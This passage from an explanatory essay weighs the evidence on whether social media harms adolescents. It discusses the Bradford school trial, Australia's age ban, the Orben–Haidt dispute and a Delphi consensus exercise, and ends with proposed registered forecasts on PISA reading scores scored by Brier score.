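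Researchers in Bradford, in northern England, are doing this with school year groups. They plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026). Some year groups will get an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it at night for six weeks, while the others will get one that only records use. The main outcome is anxiety, and the trial is due to finish on 31 May 2027.

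The 4,500 pupils provide less information than 4,500 unrelated ones would, because they come from 30 to 36 year groups and pupils in the same year resemble each other. If 2% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups, they provide about as much information as 1,200 unrelated pupils. The trial could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, or a smaller one after adjusting for pupils' anxiety at the start. The design addresses the problem of the lone quitter well, but six weeks is still short, and the registered main outcomes don't include reading or attention.

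Australia's age limit should also have taken whole groups of friends off social media at once, but it barely reduced use. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. In the regulator's larger survey, use fell by 4.4 percentage points. If quitting improved a child's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, a fall of that size would raise the average for all children by less than 0.01 standard deviations, too little for any survey to detect. A lack of improvement in Australia would therefore not be evidence that social media is harmless.

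### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

Researchers have disagreed about most of these problems while debating whether social media makes adolescents anxious and depressed. That debate is about mood more than capability, but it is the best example of people drawing different conclusions from the same data.

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, tried to prevent researchers from choosing the analysis that suited them. A survey may contain several questions about technology and dozens about well-being, and different combinations can give different answers. Their method, specification curve analysis, runs a very large number of defensible combinations and examines all the results. *Improving Transparency*, Orben's thesis chapter based on this work, reports an analysis of data on 355,358 adolescents. Technology use was associated with lower well-being but explained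 at most 0.4% of the variation, which Orben considered probably too small to justify a change in policy.

Haidt and Rausch object that averaging over all technology, all teenagers and every kind of well-being, as this approach does, could hide a larger effect of social media on girls' depression. They make the same complaint about a review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues. It found almost no correlation between social media use and overall well-being (0.01), but heavier use was correlated with higher depression (0.13) and anxiety (0.18).

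Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a correlation of 0.13 is large. In a British survey of nearly 11,000 14-year-olds, those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than an hour. Suppose that 17% of teenagers are heavy users, and that 24% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 12% of other teenagers. The correlation is then 0.13, and heavy use explains only 1.7% of the variation in depression, even though heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed. But if heavy use caused the whole difference, ending it would prevent about one in seven cases of depression.

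Neither figure shows what causes what. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that when studies that follow adolescents over time find a link, it suggests that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the studies Odgers cited don't support this, and that most of the better recent studies find that social media use predicts later depression. They accept that some studies find effects in both directions.

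The staggered arrival of a technology provides better evidence. Haidt and Rausch cite four studies, from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, in which mental health worsened after fast internet reached an area. They found one exception, an American study of broadband from 2000 to 2008, which reported better well-being and attributed it mainly to a stronger local economy. Another study found that symptoms of mental illness increased at American colleges after Facebook arrived between 2004 and 2006. This study is more convincing because fast internet brings much else besides social media.

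International comparisons support their case less. *Happiness and social media* (2026) reports that young people in North America and Western Europe have become much less happy over 15 years. Elsewhere, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is equally common. Social media could still be harmful where teenagers have fewer close family ties, for example, but someone would have to show that this explains the difference.

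### What narrowed the disagreement

In 2025, Capraro, Globig and colleagues tried to find common ground by asking more than 120 researchers to assess 26 claims drawn from Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. Their paper, *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*, used the Delphi method, in which experts comment on draft statements, the organisers revise them, and the experts rate them again.

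Nearly all the experts (97.6%) agreed that heavy use of smartphones and social media can cause some sleep problems, but the original claim was that it can cause sleep deprivation. A claim that heavy use can fragment attention became a statement that the evidence is not strong enough to confirm a causal link, and 97.4% agreed with that. The high percentages therefore measure agreement about how good the evidence is, rather than whether the original claims are true. Most experts expected benefits from a minimum age of 16, phone-free schools and giving children smartphones later, but over 93% agreed that the evidence was too preliminary to support or challenge such policies.

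The psychologist Ruben Arslan (2025, *Consensus*) doubts that the panel was balanced. He notes that several leading sceptics, including Orben and Przybylski, seem not to have taken part or to have dropped out. Some experts in the first survey also reported field studies supporting causal claims, but the final review cited no field studies for those claims. Arslan used an AI model to make most of these comparisons and checked only one of them by hand. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge some evidence that experts who were more critical were more likely to leave, but say they addressed those experts' comments. Another version of their paper leaves "consensus" out of its title, *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*.

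The process narrowed the dispute in some ways. Few of the remaining participants denied that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries, or that heavy use can disturb sleep. Separating depression from general well-being also showed that researchers often disagreed because they were measuring different things. Orben is now helping to lead the Bradford trial, which tests Haidt's argument that the effects may be larger for a group than for someone who quits alone.

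More literature reviews did not help much. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared reports that three American organisations published within about 18 months of each other. The US Surgeon General's office favoured limiting children's access to social media, while the National Academies found that the research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. The three reports cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

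The two sides also apply different standards of proof. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide whether social media is probably harmful, as in a civil trial, because they think waiting a few years to join would do children little harm. Someone who thinks bans could cut lonely teenagers off from their friends has reason to ask for stronger evidence. This part of the dispute is about how much harm a wrong decision would do, so better data on depression can't settle it alone.

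Haidt and Rausch also separate the question of whether social media is safe for teenagers now from whether it caused the decline in mental health during the 2010s. Trials can help answer the first question, but they can't repeat the 2010s without social media to answer the second. The same limit applies to wirehead collapse, because a trial might show that feeds weaken reading today without showing that they caused the fall in PISA scores.

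### Forecasts to register now

Haidt and Rausch predict that a widespread reduction in social media use would substantially improve adolescents' mental health, but they give no date or threshold. Forecasts that have both make it harder to reinterpret the results afterwards. These are suggestions for what each side could register:

| Question | When to check | A real decline predicts | An old fear predicts |
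|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average in PISA reading, for the countries behind the 2025 average of 461 | Results of the 2029 round, expected in 2030 | 450 or lower | 457 or higher |
| Correlation across countries between growth in teenagers' social media time and the fall in reading, 2025–2029 | Same | At least 0.3 | Below 0.1 |
| Reduction in anxiety in the Bradford trial, in standard deviations | By the end of 2028 | At least 0.15 | Below 0.05 |
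| Effect of phone pouches on test scores at least four years after adoption, in standard deviations | By the end of 2030 | At least 0.05 | Between −0.02 and 0.02 |
| Reduction in daily screen time at 12 among children randomly given extra reading lessons at 8 | By the end of 2032 | At least 15 minutes | Under 5 minutes |

Results between the thresholds would support neither side. PISA reading scores fell by 2.8 points a year between 2015 and 2025. Another four years at that rate would bring the OECD average down to about 450, or to about 442 at the faster rate since 2022. The forecast has to specify its group of countries, because switching to the series that gave 466 for 2025 would shift the average by 5 points without any change in how well students read.

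A low average in 2029 would show that reading was still falling, but not that feeds were responsible. The table therefore includes a forecast about differences between countries, though these would show only a correlation. The pouch forecast is better evidence of cause, but it covers a small part of children's screen time.

Each side should also give probabilities for its predictions. A common way to score them is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a believer gives a 70% chance to a reading average of 450 or lower, and a sceptic gives it 20%. If the average is that low, the believer scores 0.09 and the sceptic 0.64. If it isn't, the believer scores 0.49 and the sceptic 0.04. One result could be luck, so they should compare their scores over several forecasts.

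Most of these forecasts concern harm to individuals or to average capability. Only the one about reading lessons tests the feedback that a collapse requires. It is also the easiest to check, because schools already run trials of reading lessons and would only need to follow the children for longer and record their screen time.
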